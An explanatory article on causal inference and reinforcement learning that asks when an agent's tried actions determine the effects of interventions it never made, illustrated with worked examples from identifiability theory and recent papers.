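# Can reinforcement learning agents predict the effects of interventions they were never trained on?

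## What an agent learns by acting, and what an untried intervention asks of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave from the results of actions. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical score for the outcome, but it isn't told what the right action was. Over many rounds, it comes to favour the actions that scored well. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Go and video games, and to train robots to handle objects and navigate.

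Causal inference is the study of what would happen if someone changed something, as distinct from what tends to occur together when no one does. Its central concept is the intervention, written do(X = x), which means setting a variable X to a value x from outside and so cutting X off from its usual causes. An agent's own actions are interventions, so an agent in training gathers evidence that a researcher with only survey data lacks.

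It is less clear how far that evidence extends. A household robot that has spent a year turning the thermostat up and down should be able to predict what the thermostat does, but it may have no idea what opening a window would do. Turning the thermostat is a trained intervention, meaning that its results were in the training data, whether this agent or another carried it out. Opening the window was absent from training, so it is a novel intervention.

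### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent observes a state s, which describes its situation, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. In many problems the agent sees only part of the state, as in a maze where it cannot see past the next wall.

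A policy, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it needs 17. Regret is how much less expected reward a policy earns than the best possible policy.

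The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) divides ways of finding a good policy into two broad kinds, according to whether the agent first learns how its environment works. A model-free agent skips this step and learns either a policy directly or a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and behaving well afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, moves the estimate for the pair just tried towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the simplest version, Q is a table with one entry per state-action pair, and an entry changes only when the agent has data on that pair.

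A model-based agent first learns a world model, which predicts what follows a given action in a given situation, and then uses it to work out a policy. "Model" has a weaker meaning here than in causal inference, because any learned estimate of P(s′ | s, a) counts as a world model. The agent fits this estimate to the same limited set of tried state-action pairs.

Where an agent's data comes from matters as much as how the agent uses it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three arrangements. In online learning, the agent acts with its current policy and updates that policy from what happens. In classic off-policy learning, it also keeps the data its earlier policies collected. In offline learning, it receives a fixed dataset and does not interact with the environment until training is over. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour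 policy, and in offline learning it may belong to someone or something else, such as a doctor, a driver or an older program. Offline learning is attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in healthcare and driving.

### Causal models and the do-operator

A causal model is a graph of what causes what, with a mechanism for each variable. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) writes each variable as Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ is the set of the variable's direct causes (its parents in the graph), Uᵢ is unexplained noise, and fᵢ is the mechanism. To compute the result of an intervention that sets X to x, written do(X = x), one deletes the arrows into X, fixes X at x, leaves every other mechanism unchanged, and works forward through the graph. A causal model therefore describes a family of probability distributions, one for each possible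 intervention, while a statistical model describes only one distribution.

A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant. A soft intervention changes the variable's mechanism but keeps some of its dependence on other variables. For example, a policy that brakes when the road is wet and accelerates when it is dry is a soft intervention on the pedals.

Reinforcement learning environments already have this form. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* writes the next state as a function of the current state, the action and some noise, and notes that causality researchers call this a structural equation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) makes the broader claim that every standard reinforcement learning setting implicitly encodes a causal model.

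An agent's actions correspond only partly to the interventions in a causal model. Schulte and Poupart (2024) point out in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that reinforcement learning theory usually treats the state as a single unit, whereas a causal model splits it into variables with separate mechanisms. The do-operator can also set any of those variables, including ones that the agent's actions don't affect. In their model of a football or hockey attack, one can compute the effect of making a player shoot, but also of injuring the player or moving the player away from the goal. A world model that takes only the agent's own actions as input has no input for specifying the injury.

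### Seeing exercise and assigning exercise

The difference between seeing and doing is easiest to follow with numbers. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of exercise, heart health and age. Age influences both how much people exercise and how healthy their hearts are, so it is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. The counts below describe an invented group of 200 people.

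| Age | Exercises | People | Healthy heart | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Yes | 80 | 72 | 0.90 |
| Young | No | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Old | Yes | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Old | No | 80 | 32 | 0.40 |

Of the 100 people who exercise, 72 + 10 = 82 have healthy hearts, so P(health | exercise) = 0.82. Of the 100 who do not, 16 + 32 = 48 have healthy hearts, so P(health | no exercise) = 0.48. Exercise seems to raise the probability of a healthy heart by 34 percentage points.

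Suppose now that somebody makes all 200 people exercise. Half of them are young and half are old, and the order to exercise does not change anybody's age. So

P(health | do(exercise)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70.

Stopping everybody from exercising gives 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60. The true effect of exercise in this invented population is 10 points. The other 24 points of the observed gap between exercisers and non-exercisers arise because exercisers are mostly young.

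Both calculations average the same shares, 0.90 and 0.50. They differ in the weights. Seeing uses the ages of the people who happen to exercise, 80 per cent young and 20 per cent old, and doing uses the ages of the whole group:

P(H | E = e) = Σ P(H | e, A) P(A | e)

P(H | do(E = e)) = Σ P(H | e, A) P(A)

where each sum runs over the ages A. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction with sailors and scurvy. The conditional probability describes the sailors who ate fruit, and the interventional one describes a crew in which everyone has to.

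Without the age column, the effect of making everybody exercise can't be calculated. The remaining data show that 82 of 100 exercisers and 48 of 100 non-exercisers are healthy, and several causal models fit those counts perfectly. If exercise affects health and the two have no common cause, the share of healthy people would be 0.82 if everybody exercised. If age affects both, as in the table, the share would be 0.70. If healthy hearts lead people to exercise and exercise itself has no effect on health, the share would stay at 0.65, its current value in the whole group. An effect is identifiable when every causal model that fits the available data and stated assumptions gives the same answer. These three models give different answers, so the effect is not identifiable from these counts, and a larger sample would not help.

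An experimenter could work around the missing column by tossing a coin for each person to decide who exercises. Because the toss doesn't depend on age, exercisers and non-exercisers would have the same mix of ages, and the unadjusted share of healthy people among those assigned to exercise would be near 0.70. An agent that explores at random chooses its actions in much the same way.

### Pearl's claim about untried actions

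Judea Pearl, whose do-operator the calculation above uses, has been sceptical of machine learning for this reason. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) says that current systems work almost entirely in a statistical, model-free mode, and concludes that they "cannot reason about interventions and retrospection". Stated that broadly, the criticism does not apply to reinforcement learning, because its agents intervene all the time.

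In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) asks whether reinforcement learning matches causal models in predicting the effects of interventions, and answers with "a qualified YES". During training, the agent evaluates many interventional quantities of the form E[Y | do(Iₖ), s], the expected stream of payoffs Y from taking action Iₖ in state s. But it learns the consequences of the interventions it deployed and "ONLY those interventions". For actions not tried in training, he writes, "a causal model is required".

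He supports this with two small graphs. In both, the agent has practised setting one variable and must predict the effect of setting another. In one graph, a short formula gives the answer from the results the agent already has, but in the other, no algorithm could derive it from those results. An agent that doesn't know the graph cannot tell whether its past trials are enough to make the prediction.

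Trials of one action do not by themselves determine the effect of another. This is hard to dispute, and it is clearest for an agent with a table of Q-values, where the entry for an untried action still holds its initial value. A neural network is a harder case because it returns a value for any input, including an action it has never taken. That value may well be right, but we would still need to explain why.

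Schölkopf and colleagues consider whether one huge model could be trained on so many interventions that it generalises to the rest. They argue that nobody can verify in advance that the training data are diverse enough, and that if they are not, the error on unseen changes may be arbitrarily large in the worst case. They add that a learner which ignores valid assumptions about causal structure should do worse than one which uses them. They concede, however, that bigger models with bigger datasets often do well on benchmarks built to test generalisation. Their worst-case argument shows that success is not guaranteed, but not that a given network will fail on a given intervention. Pearl's requirement of a causal model is likewise stronger as a statement about guarantees than as a forecast. He also leaves open where that model comes from. People might supply it, or the agent might acquire it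 in training.

### Why an agent's own experience is already causal

Several causality researchers had urged the use of causal models in reinforcement learning, and Schulte and Poupart ask when this would change any answer. They argue that it often would not for an agent that learns online, because the conditional probabilities such an agent estimates are already causal effects.

Rewards come after actions, so a reward cannot have caused the action before it. What could still separate seeing from doing is a hidden common cause of the two. When the agent chooses its own actions, though, it chooses them on the strength of what it observes, perhaps with some random exploration added, and it has access to those observations when it learns. Every cause that the action shares with the reward is therefore something the agent can take into account. The formal result is a lemma. If a set of variables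 X includes all the direct causes of the action A, then

P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a).

In the exercise table, for example, age is the only cause of exercise. Among young people who exercise, the share with healthy hearts is 0.90 whether they chose to exercise or someone made them.

In a worked example about an attack on goal, a player shoots if and only if they are healthy and close to the goal. The shot goes in if and only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy. Player and goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2. An athlete who learns from their own play knows whether they are healthy. If they are healthy and close to the goal, a shot has a 1/2 chance of going in, whether they choose to take it or are made to. A coach who learns from match records that omit health also finds that half of the shots from close range go in. But if the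 coach orders a player of unknown health to shoot from there, the chance is 1/4, because only healthy players choose to shoot, while the player given the order has a 1/2 chance of being unhealthy.

Confounding arises when the learner has less information than the behaviour policy had. In another of Schulte and Poupart's examples, a driving program learns from drone footage of human drivers, who braked when they saw the tail lights of the car in front, but the footage does not show tail lights. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same gap: offline data provide the observational transition P(s′ | s, a), but evaluating a policy requires the interventional one. Offline data are not always confounded, however. AlphaGo first trained on records of expert Go games, in which both players see the whole board. In the published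 version of *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), Schulte and Poupart therefore base the condition on whether the learning agent could itself execute the behaviour policy, given what it can observe.

The argument assumes that the agent has access to all the causes of its actions. People often don't. Schulte and Poupart discuss Bareinboim's example of a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk he is, and they answer that a computer program has a defined set of inputs, so the causes of its choices are unlikely to be hidden from it. That seems right for the agent as a whole but less certain for its parts. Schölkopf and colleagues note that many learned world models cover only part of the environment, and that the omitted part can then be an unobserved confounder of the agent's actions and rewards.

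None of this conflicts with Pearl's claim, because the lemma concerns actions that somebody took. To estimate P(Y | X = x, A = a) from experience, the agent averages the outcomes from the times it took action a in situation x. If it never did, it has nothing to average. Players in the football example never shoot while injured, so no amount of play or match data includes an injured player's shot. The coach's correct answer of 1/4 is the average of 1/2 for a healthy player and 0 for an injured one, and the 0 comes from the scoring rule that Schulte and Poupart wrote into their model. The athlete lacks this data too, and would have to shoot while injured, or know how injury affects a shot, to learn what such a shot achieves.

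### Six ways for an intervention to be new

Interventions never tried in training vary widely in difficulty, so a report that an agent handled a novel intervention means little unless we know how the intervention was new. The household robot can illustrate all of these cases.

The first kind of untried intervention gives a new value to a variable the agent has already set. The robot has baked bread at 180 and 220 degrees, and has to predict how a loaf will turn out at 200 or 280. It knows that temperature affects bread, but it also needs to know what that effect is at temperatures it hasn't tried. For 200 degrees, it can probably assume that bread changes smoothly with heat. But 280 degrees is well outside the range of the support, the set of values that occur in the training data, and a smooth curve fitted to the earlier loaves may miss the temperature at which the crust burns.

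To predict the effect of changing a variable it has never changed before, the robot needs to know part of the causal graph. Suppose it has only ever worked the thermostat but has watched the residents open and close the windows. In its records, open windows go with warm rooms, because people open windows in hot weather. If it opens a window in January to warm the room, the room will get colder. It would have to know what makes the residents open windows, and how an open window affects the room when the weather is held fixed, to predict this. More experience with the thermostat will teach it this only if the thermostat happens to be related to the window in the right way.

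A new combination of actions can go wrong even when the agent knows each action well. The robot has run the kettle and the electric heater many times, but never both at once. Each works on its own, but together they trip the fuse and cut power to the kitchen. The support includes each setting but not the pair. To predict the outcome, the robot has to know whether the two effects add up or interact, which here means knowing that the two sockets share a circuit with a limit.

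An intervention can also be untried because it takes a familiar action in a situation where nobody ever took it. The robot's training data show the owner mopping the kitchen tiles with plenty of water and sweeping the oak floor in the hall, but never wet mopping the oak. To predict what would happen if she did, the robot needs to know which features of a situation change the action's effect, which here include the floor being wood but not its colour. Such gaps are seldom accidental. The owner keeps water off the oak because it would warp, so the data contain no example of the damage she was avoiding, just as the match records contain no injured shots. Offline learning constantly faces this problem, because a policy can improve on the behaviour policy only by departing from it at some point.

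A new kind of action or tool may have no counterpart in training at all. How much that matters depends on what the tool acts on. Give the robot a slow cooker, when it has only used the hob. If the slow cooker affects the stew purely through temperature, and the robot already knows what each temperature does to a stew, then it only has to find out how hot the new pot gets. Pearl gives the general rule for a new intervention I that affects the outcome Y only through a variable X, with no hidden confounders:

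E(Y | do(I)) = Σ P(x | do(I)) E[Y | do(x)]

where the sum runs over the values x. His own case is a new diet that affects life expectancy by lowering cholesterol. The rule fails if the tool has side effects that bypass X. A pressure cooker also changes the pressure, which the hob never did, and the robot's knowledge of stews at ordinary pressure does not cover it.

Last, the whole causal graph may be new, and the agent may be able to explore it first. Suppose the robot moves to another house, where the switches control different lights, and has an hour alone before the family asks it to light the porch. What it remembers of the old wiring is useless or misleading. It needs a method for choosing which switches to flip, inferring the wiring from the results, and using the wiring to answer the request. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes generalising across the states of one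 environment from generalising across environments, such as the randomly generated levels of a video game. The unfamiliar house requires generalising across environments. Meta-reinforcement learning aims at this ability by training a network on many different tasks so that it learns how to learn a new task within one episode.

If a robot flipped the porch switch during its free hour, flipping it again when the family asks is not a new intervention. A demanding test has to require something that exploration did not directly reveal. Dasgupta and colleagues designed such a test. In each episode, their agent faces a new causal graph and may set variables to +5. The final question concerns a variable set to −5, a value they chose so that memorising the earlier results would not be enough.

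## Checking whether the tried actions settle the effect of the untried one

Suppose an agent has only ever set a variable to +5 and must predict the effect of setting it to −5. If every effect in its world is proportional to its cause, the effect at −5 is the effect at +5 with the sign reversed. But if effects can have thresholds, the agent can't determine the effect at −5 from its results at +5 alone, because two variables can have the same effect at +5 even if, at negative values, one lowers the outcome and the other does nothing.

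*Disentangling Causal Effects from Sets of Interventions* (Jeunen, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that an effect is not identifiable if two causal models match on everything the agent saw but give different effects for the new action. Any learner would get the same data under both models and make the same prediction, so it would be wrong under at least one.

Anyone testing an agent on a novel intervention should therefore first look for such a pair of worlds. If one exists, a wrong prediction is no evidence against the agent, and a right one is little evidence for it, because the agent's built-in biases may have happened to match the world the tester chose. The tester can then fairly ask the agent only to report its uncertainty or to pick an experiment that would distinguish the two worlds.

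Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost all causal models, observation alone leaves the effects of interventions undetermined, however much data and computing power the learner has. An agent's data, however, come from interventions on some variables. Whether those data determine the effect of intervening on another variable depends on how the variables are connected.

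### Pearl's two graphs

In both of the graphs behind Pearl's argument, the agent has practised setting Z and recorded what happened to X and Y. It has never set X, and it has to predict P(y | do(x)). The example comes from *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012), where Z is a person's diet, X their cholesterol level and Y heart disease. A trial can assign diets but can't set cholesterol directly. Below, x stands for low cholesterol and y for a healthy heart.

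| | Visible arrows | Hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph (a) | Z → X → Y | One of Z and X, another of Z and Y |
| Graph (b) | Z → X → Y | One of Z and Y, another of X and Y |

In graph (a), we can't determine how cholesterol affects the heart from the records without a trial. Diet lowers cholesterol, and the hidden trait that leads people to choose that diet may also protect their hearts, so people with low cholesterol could have healthier hearts even if cholesterol had no effect. Comparing only people on the same diet doesn't solve the problem, because two hidden traits influence the choice of diet. Among people who made the same choice, those without one trait are more likely to have the other, which creates a new link between cholesterol and heart health.

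Assigning the diet removes both difficulties, and the answer follows in three steps:

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | x, do(z)) = P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z))

The first step adds an intervention on diet. This changes nothing, because diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, which is already fixed at x. The second step replaces setting cholesterol with observing it. This is valid here because assigning the diet stops the hidden traits from influencing it, and graph (a) contains no other common cause of cholesterol and heart health. In general, though, this replacement is the error in the exercise example. The third step applies the definition of conditional probability. The resulting expression contains only interventions on Z, which the agent has carried out.

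Suppose the trial puts everyone on diet z. 80 per cent of them have low cholesterol, and 60 per cent have both low cholesterol and a healthy heart. Then P(y | do(x)) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If a new drug lowers cholesterol and does nothing else, three quarters of the people who take it should have healthy hearts, although no one in the data took it. The formula needs data from only one diet, but that diet must sometimes produce low cholesterol, because otherwise the denominator is zero.

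Graph (b) moves one hidden cause, perhaps a gene, so that it directly affects both cholesterol and the heart. The first step still holds, but the second fails, because people whose cholesterol fell on the diet may have different genes from people whose cholesterol did not. The trial shows how hearts fare under low cholesterol only for the 80 per cent who reached it, and they contribute 0.6 to P(y | do(x)). Nobody has seen the other 20 per cent with low cholesterol. If a share q of them would have healthy hearts in that state, then P(y | do(x)) = 0.6 + 0.2q. In graph (a) they are like everyone else, so q is 0.75 and the total is again 0.75. In graph (b), q could be anything from 0 to 1, so the total could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Testing more people on the same diet would not narrow this range. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that no formula recovers the effect in graph (b), even from observational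 data combined with trials of every diet.

A learner that doesn't know the graph can divide 0.6 by 0.8 to get 0.75 whether graph (a) or graph (b) is true. Its one partial check is to try a second diet, because in graph (a) the ratio must be the same for every diet. A ratio of 0.9 would rule out graph (a), but a second 0.75 would leave graph (b) possible, because people whose cholesterol responds to some diet may all have the same heart risk while those who never respond have another. The example therefore supports Pearl's point that a learner without the graph cannot tell whether its trials are enough.

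### Experiments on other variables

A surrogate experiment is an experiment on one variable that stands in for an experiment on another. Bareinboim and Pearl give an exact condition for when surrogates are enough, assuming the learner knows the graph and has both observational data and experiments on every subset of a set of variables Z. The effect of X on Y is identifiable exactly when observational data alone determine it or some subset of Z meets two requirements: every directed path from that subset to Y passes through X, and the effect would be identifiable from observational data in the graph with all arrows into that subset removed. Both of Pearl's graphs meet the first requirement. Removing the arrows into Z eliminates the confounding between X and Y in graph (a), but the gene still confounds them in graph (b).

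The requirement about paths matters for agents that practise with tools. If the diet also acts on the heart directly, a trial may show what low cholesterol does for people held on that diet, but it won't show what it does for people who eat as they please. A corollary of the theorem is that when observation can't determine the effect of X on Y, adding experiments on variables that lie between X and Y can't determine it either. So an agent that has mastered the later stages of a process hasn't learned from that practice how to start it.

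Agents usually have data from a mixture of experiments. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) reviews when such data are enough to identify an effect. If each dataset records some of the variables while an experimenter sets all the others, an algorithm can determine whether any given effect is identifiable and, if it is, return a formula for it. The algorithm splits the target effect into pieces, one for each cluster of variables linked by hidden common causes. Each piece must be computable from a single dataset, so combining datasets doesn't help with a piece that none of them can supply alone, even if together they cover every variable.

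Kivva and colleagues extend the result to effects within a given situation, P(y | do(x), z), which an agent needs when it observes its situation before choosing an action. Such an effect can be identifiable even when the joint effect on outcome and situation is not, because the unknown parts sometimes cancel. They list the problem as unsolved when each dataset fixes some variables, includes only cases with certain values of others, and records only some of the rest. Real agent logs can easily have all three of these features.

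The theory also assumes positivity, which means that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Kivva and colleagues stress that this assumption is crucial, and they criticise earlier proofs for using models that violate it. Trained agents often violate it too, just as the footballers did by never shooting while injured. A formula that requires the missing data then can't be used, even if the graph would otherwise allow the effect to be calculated.

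In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues count this kind of calculation as a way for an agent to learn policies, alongside online and off-policy learning. The calculation requires a graph, which few agents are given. In *CIDER-FM*, Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by training a neural network on a large collection of synthetic causal models. They then give it several datasets from one unknown system, some observational and some experimental, and it returns a probability distribution over the outcome of an intervention that may appear in none of them. They show that, depending on the system, a surrogate experiment may be unnecessary, may settle the answer, or may only narrow the range of possible answers, as the diet trial did in graph (b). In one case study, adding 64 rows from an experiment on another variable to 256 observational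 rows made the network's prediction more precise.

This approach does not solve the problem of paired worlds. Where two causal models fit all the data, an ideal version of such a network weighs them by how common each was in its synthetic training set. Gao and colleagues prove that adding a surrogate experiment never increases this ideal version's expected squared error, but that error is averaged over the synthetic worlds. We have to assume that the weights suit the real system, much as we had to assume the graph. The advantage of such a network is that it can show uncertainty by returning a wide or two-peaked distribution, where a plain formula would return a single number.

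### Two levers and a light

When the untried action is a new combination of familiar ones, it is just as easy to construct two worlds that fit the agent's data equally well but differ in the combination's effect.

A hidden switch, U, is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Two levers, X₁ and X₂, normally take its value, so both are at 0 or both are at 1. A light, Y, never comes on in world A. In world B, it comes on when both levers are at 1 and U is 0. The agent sees the levers and the light but not U.

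| What the agent does | Levers when U = 0 | Levers when U = 1 | Light in world A | Light in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Never | Never |
| Sets X₁ to 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Never | Never |
| Sets X₁ to 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | Never | Never |
| Sets X₂ to 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | Never | Never |
| Sets X₂ to 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | Never | Never |
| Sets both to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Never | Half the time |

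If the agent only watches, or moves one lever at a time, both levers are at 1 only when U is 1, and then the light stays off in both worlds. The lever positions also occur with the same frequencies in both worlds, so even a million trials would not help the agent tell them apart. When the agent first sets both levers to 1 itself, U is 0 with probability one half, and in that case the light comes on in world B.

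The example is awkward for a tester because the data already include many cases with both levers at 1, as well as every other pair of positions. A check that the test settings lie within the support would therefore pass, and an agent that averaged past outcomes at 1 and 1 would predict "no light" with great confidence. The test is new because the agent itself sets both levers to 1, which breaks the usual link between their positions and U. If the agent had been able to see U, it would have found no record of both levers at 1 with U at 0.

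The published counterexamples have the same structure. *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* (Saengkyongam and Silva, 2020) describes two systems in which one lever partly drives the other. Both systems have the same probabilities under observation and under every single-lever intervention. But setting the first lever to 0 and the second to 1 never produces the outcome in one system and produces it with probability p in the other, where p can be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

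Training on a combination of actions also doesn't settle what each action does alone. Jeunen and colleagues describe two systems in which the outcome is X₁ × X₂ plus noise, and X₂ is always twice X₁ when nobody intervenes. In the first system, X₁ alone determines X₂. In the second, X₁ contributes half of X₂'s value and a hidden factor contributes the rest. Setting both variables gives the same results in the two systems, but setting only X₁ to 1 gives an expected outcome of 2 in the first and 1 in the second, because X₂ responds differently to X₁. An agent trained only by setting both variables could not tell what setting one would do when the other is left to respond as it normally does.

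### When separate effects add up

The tried actions can settle the effect of an untried one if we assume enough about how the environment works. The simplest assumption is that effects add. For example, an agent might have two levers, both at 0, and learn that moving the first to 1 raises the outcome by 2 and moving the second to 1 raises it by 3. If effects add, moving both raises the outcome by 5. But if the levers also interact, adding another 4 when both are at 1, moving both raises it by 9. Trying one lever at a time can't reveal the interaction, because it has no effect unless both levers are at 1, so the agent would have to try both together to learn that the assumption was wrong.

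Hidden causes make the sum harder, because the levers then no longer rest at 0 but move with things the agent can't see. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, prove that the joint effect is still identifiable under two assumptions. The outcome must be a sum of separate terms, one for each lever together with its own hidden cause, plus noise, and no hidden cause may act on two levers. The lever positions must also cover the same range in every dataset. The data required are observations of the undisturbed system and one set of experiments for each lever. With two levers the proof comes down to

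E[Y | do(a₁, a₂)] = E[Y | do(a₁), a₂] + E[Y | a₁, do(a₂)] − E[Y | a₁, a₂]

Each lever contributes one amount when the agent sets it and another when the agent only sees it in that position, because a position the lever reached by itself is evidence about its hidden cause. If the first lever contributes 2 when set and 2.5 when seen, and the second contributes 3 when set and 3.5 when seen, then the three quantities on the right are 2 + 3.5 = 5.5, 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 and 2.5 + 3.5 = 6. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 5, the sum of the two "set" contributions.

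In world B the same formula gives 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, but the true answer is one half. That world breaks both parts of the assumption about the outcome, because a single hidden switch drives both levers and the light depends on the switch and the two levers together. The single-lever data show no sign of this, so again the failure would appear only in a joint trial. As a compromise, Kekić and colleagues suggest grouping levers that might interact and trying each group together. Additivity then has to hold only between groups, and the experimenter needs one experimental dataset per group. They also warn that real systems can be far from additive. In ecology, several threats at once have done more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and additive models underestimated the risk of extinction.

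In tests on 100 randomly generated systems with five levers each, the method was nearly as accurate as a model trained directly on joint interventions and clearly more accurate than a regression on the pooled data. But the systems were built to be additive, so the tests confirm the theorem without measuring how often real systems are additive. The method also needed over ten times as much data as direct training to reach similar accuracy. A tester should therefore also allow for the possibility that an agent could learn the answer in principle but fails because it has had too little practice.

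Saengkyongam and Silva restrict the hidden causes but let the levers interact with each other. In their theorem, each variable is any function of the variables before it, plus noise, and the noise terms follow a joint normal distribution whose correlations represent the hidden causes. The theorem requires continuous variables and a known graph. Observational data and one set of single-lever experiments per lever then identify the joint effect. The single-lever experiments show how strongly the hidden causes distort the outcome at each pair of lever positions. Subtracting this distortion from the observed averages leaves the effect of the levers, including any interaction between them. This works because the combinations of lever positions already occur in the observational data.

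The agent can check part of this assumption without a joint trial by setting the first lever and measuring the scatter in the second, which should be bell-shaped and equally wide at every setting. If it isn't, the theorem doesn't apply. On simulated data based on a gene network with nine treatments, the method stayed accurate as hidden confounding grew, while ordinary regression got much worse. The method's predictions were least certain for joint settings that the undisturbed system rarely reached.

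### When the system splits into factors

Additivity is an assumption about one outcome, whereas *Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023) makes an assumption about the whole distribution of the system's variables. In its interventional factor model, that distribution is proportional to a product of factors, each of which depends on only a few of the switches an experimenter can flip. The model specifies only which switches act together. It does not specify the direction of causation, and it allows feedback loops and hidden variables.

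Take three switches. Suppose one factor depends on switches 1 and 2 and another on switches 2 and 3, so that no factor contains both 1 and 3. Write 110 for "switches 1 and 2 on, switch 3 off". The experimenter has tried every setting except the two in which switches 1 and 3 are both on. The distribution for 111 nevertheless follows:

p(x; 111) ∝ p(x; 110) × p(x; 011) / p(x; 010)

The factors that don't belong to 111 cancel because each appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. For a lamp that is either on or off, the rule applies directly to the odds. If the odds that the lamp is on are 2 to 1 under 010, 6 to 1 under 110 and 4 to 1 under 011, then the odds under 111 are 6 × 4 / 2 = 12 to 1, a probability of about 0.92.

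The general theorem requires every setting, tried or untried, to allow the same set of outcomes. For each factor, the data must also include all combinations of that factor's switches, with the other switches off. Finally, the switches must overlap from factor to factor in a way that the calculation can follow as a tree. A companion theorem covers other cases by turning the problem into a set of linear equations. A solution, if one exists, shows which known distributions to multiply and which to divide by. With three factors, one for each pair of switches, the seven other settings are enough to determine 111. If all three switches share one factor, 111 itself must be tried.

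The lamp in world B would fail the condition on outcomes, because it never comes on in training but does in the test. An experimenter can detect a wrong factorisation by running a setting whose outcome the formula predicts and comparing the actual outcome with the prediction. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues count being able to test the model this way as an advantage over graphs with hidden variables, where it can be harder to say what evidence would count against the model.

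They tested the approach on two biological systems, a protein signalling network with four switches and a bacterial gene network with ten. The training data covered the undisturbed system and each switch alone. The tests covered the 11 remaining settings of the protein network and all 45 pairs in the gene network. Neither dataset included experiments that combined switches, so they used simulators fitted to the data to generate the outcomes treated as true. On the protein network, where the switches' effects were far from additive, a standard learning algorithm with no structural assumptions had difficulty generalising. On the gene network the same algorithm did surprisingly well, with results practically indistinguishable from those of linear regression.

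A learner with no causal assumptions can predict the effects of new combinations of actions well if those effects are nearly additive, because smooth curve-fitting tends to add effects up by default. It is therefore worth checking whether plain addition would have passed the same test before taking an agent's success on new combinations as a sign that it has learned more than how to add effects.

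### Values and actions beyond the training range

The same difficulty arises with a single familiar variable when it is set to a new value. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) proves that learning the average outcome for each tried value of an action is not enough to predict the effect of untried values, because two models can agree on those averages over the whole training range and differ outside it. The paper also shows how to use information beyond the averages that the data may contain.

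The household robot has set the oven dial between 180 and 220 and wants to know what would happen at 280. Suppose the true heat changes linearly with the dial setting but also fluctuates, occasionally reaching 280 when the dial is at 220. The robot can use the linear relationship to predict the range of heats that a setting of 280 would produce, and use the loaves baked during the fluctuations to learn what each of those heats does to bread. This requires the dial's effect on heat to be linear, but the effect of heat on bread can take any form.

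In the theorem, an action A shifts a hidden state Z linearly, Z = MA + V, where V is random variation independent of the action. The outcome is any smooth function of Z plus noise, and the noise may be related to V. If V can take any value, the effect of every action is identifiable, including actions far outside the training range. The agent need not observe Z directly and may have only a scrambled view of it, such as a camera image, provided that different states always look different. A second theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, the agent can recover Z up to stretching, rotating and shifting, which is enough to identify the effects. The data consist of actions, observations and outcomes, with the actions chosen independently of the hidden variation. Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that the set-up fits reinforcement learning, with Z as the latent state and the outcome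 as the reward.

The method learns a representation of the observations and requires the representation's average to change linearly with the action. If no representation can do this while preserving the information in the observations, the linear assumption is false within the training range. This check can't detect failures outside that range. For example, if turning an oven's dial past 250 has no effect, data from settings between 180 and 220 could still satisfy the linear constraint.

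In simulations with a wavy outcome function, the method extrapolated almost perfectly when the training range was wide and less well when it was narrow, while an ordinary neural network failed outside the range. The method also did much better than the network when training actions lay between −1 and 1 in each dimension and test actions between −3 and −1. All the data were synthetic and satisfied the linear assumption. The method also requires that V can take any value. Rare values are enough to meet this requirement in theory, but in practice the robot learns very little from a heat that the oven reaches once in ten thousand loaves.

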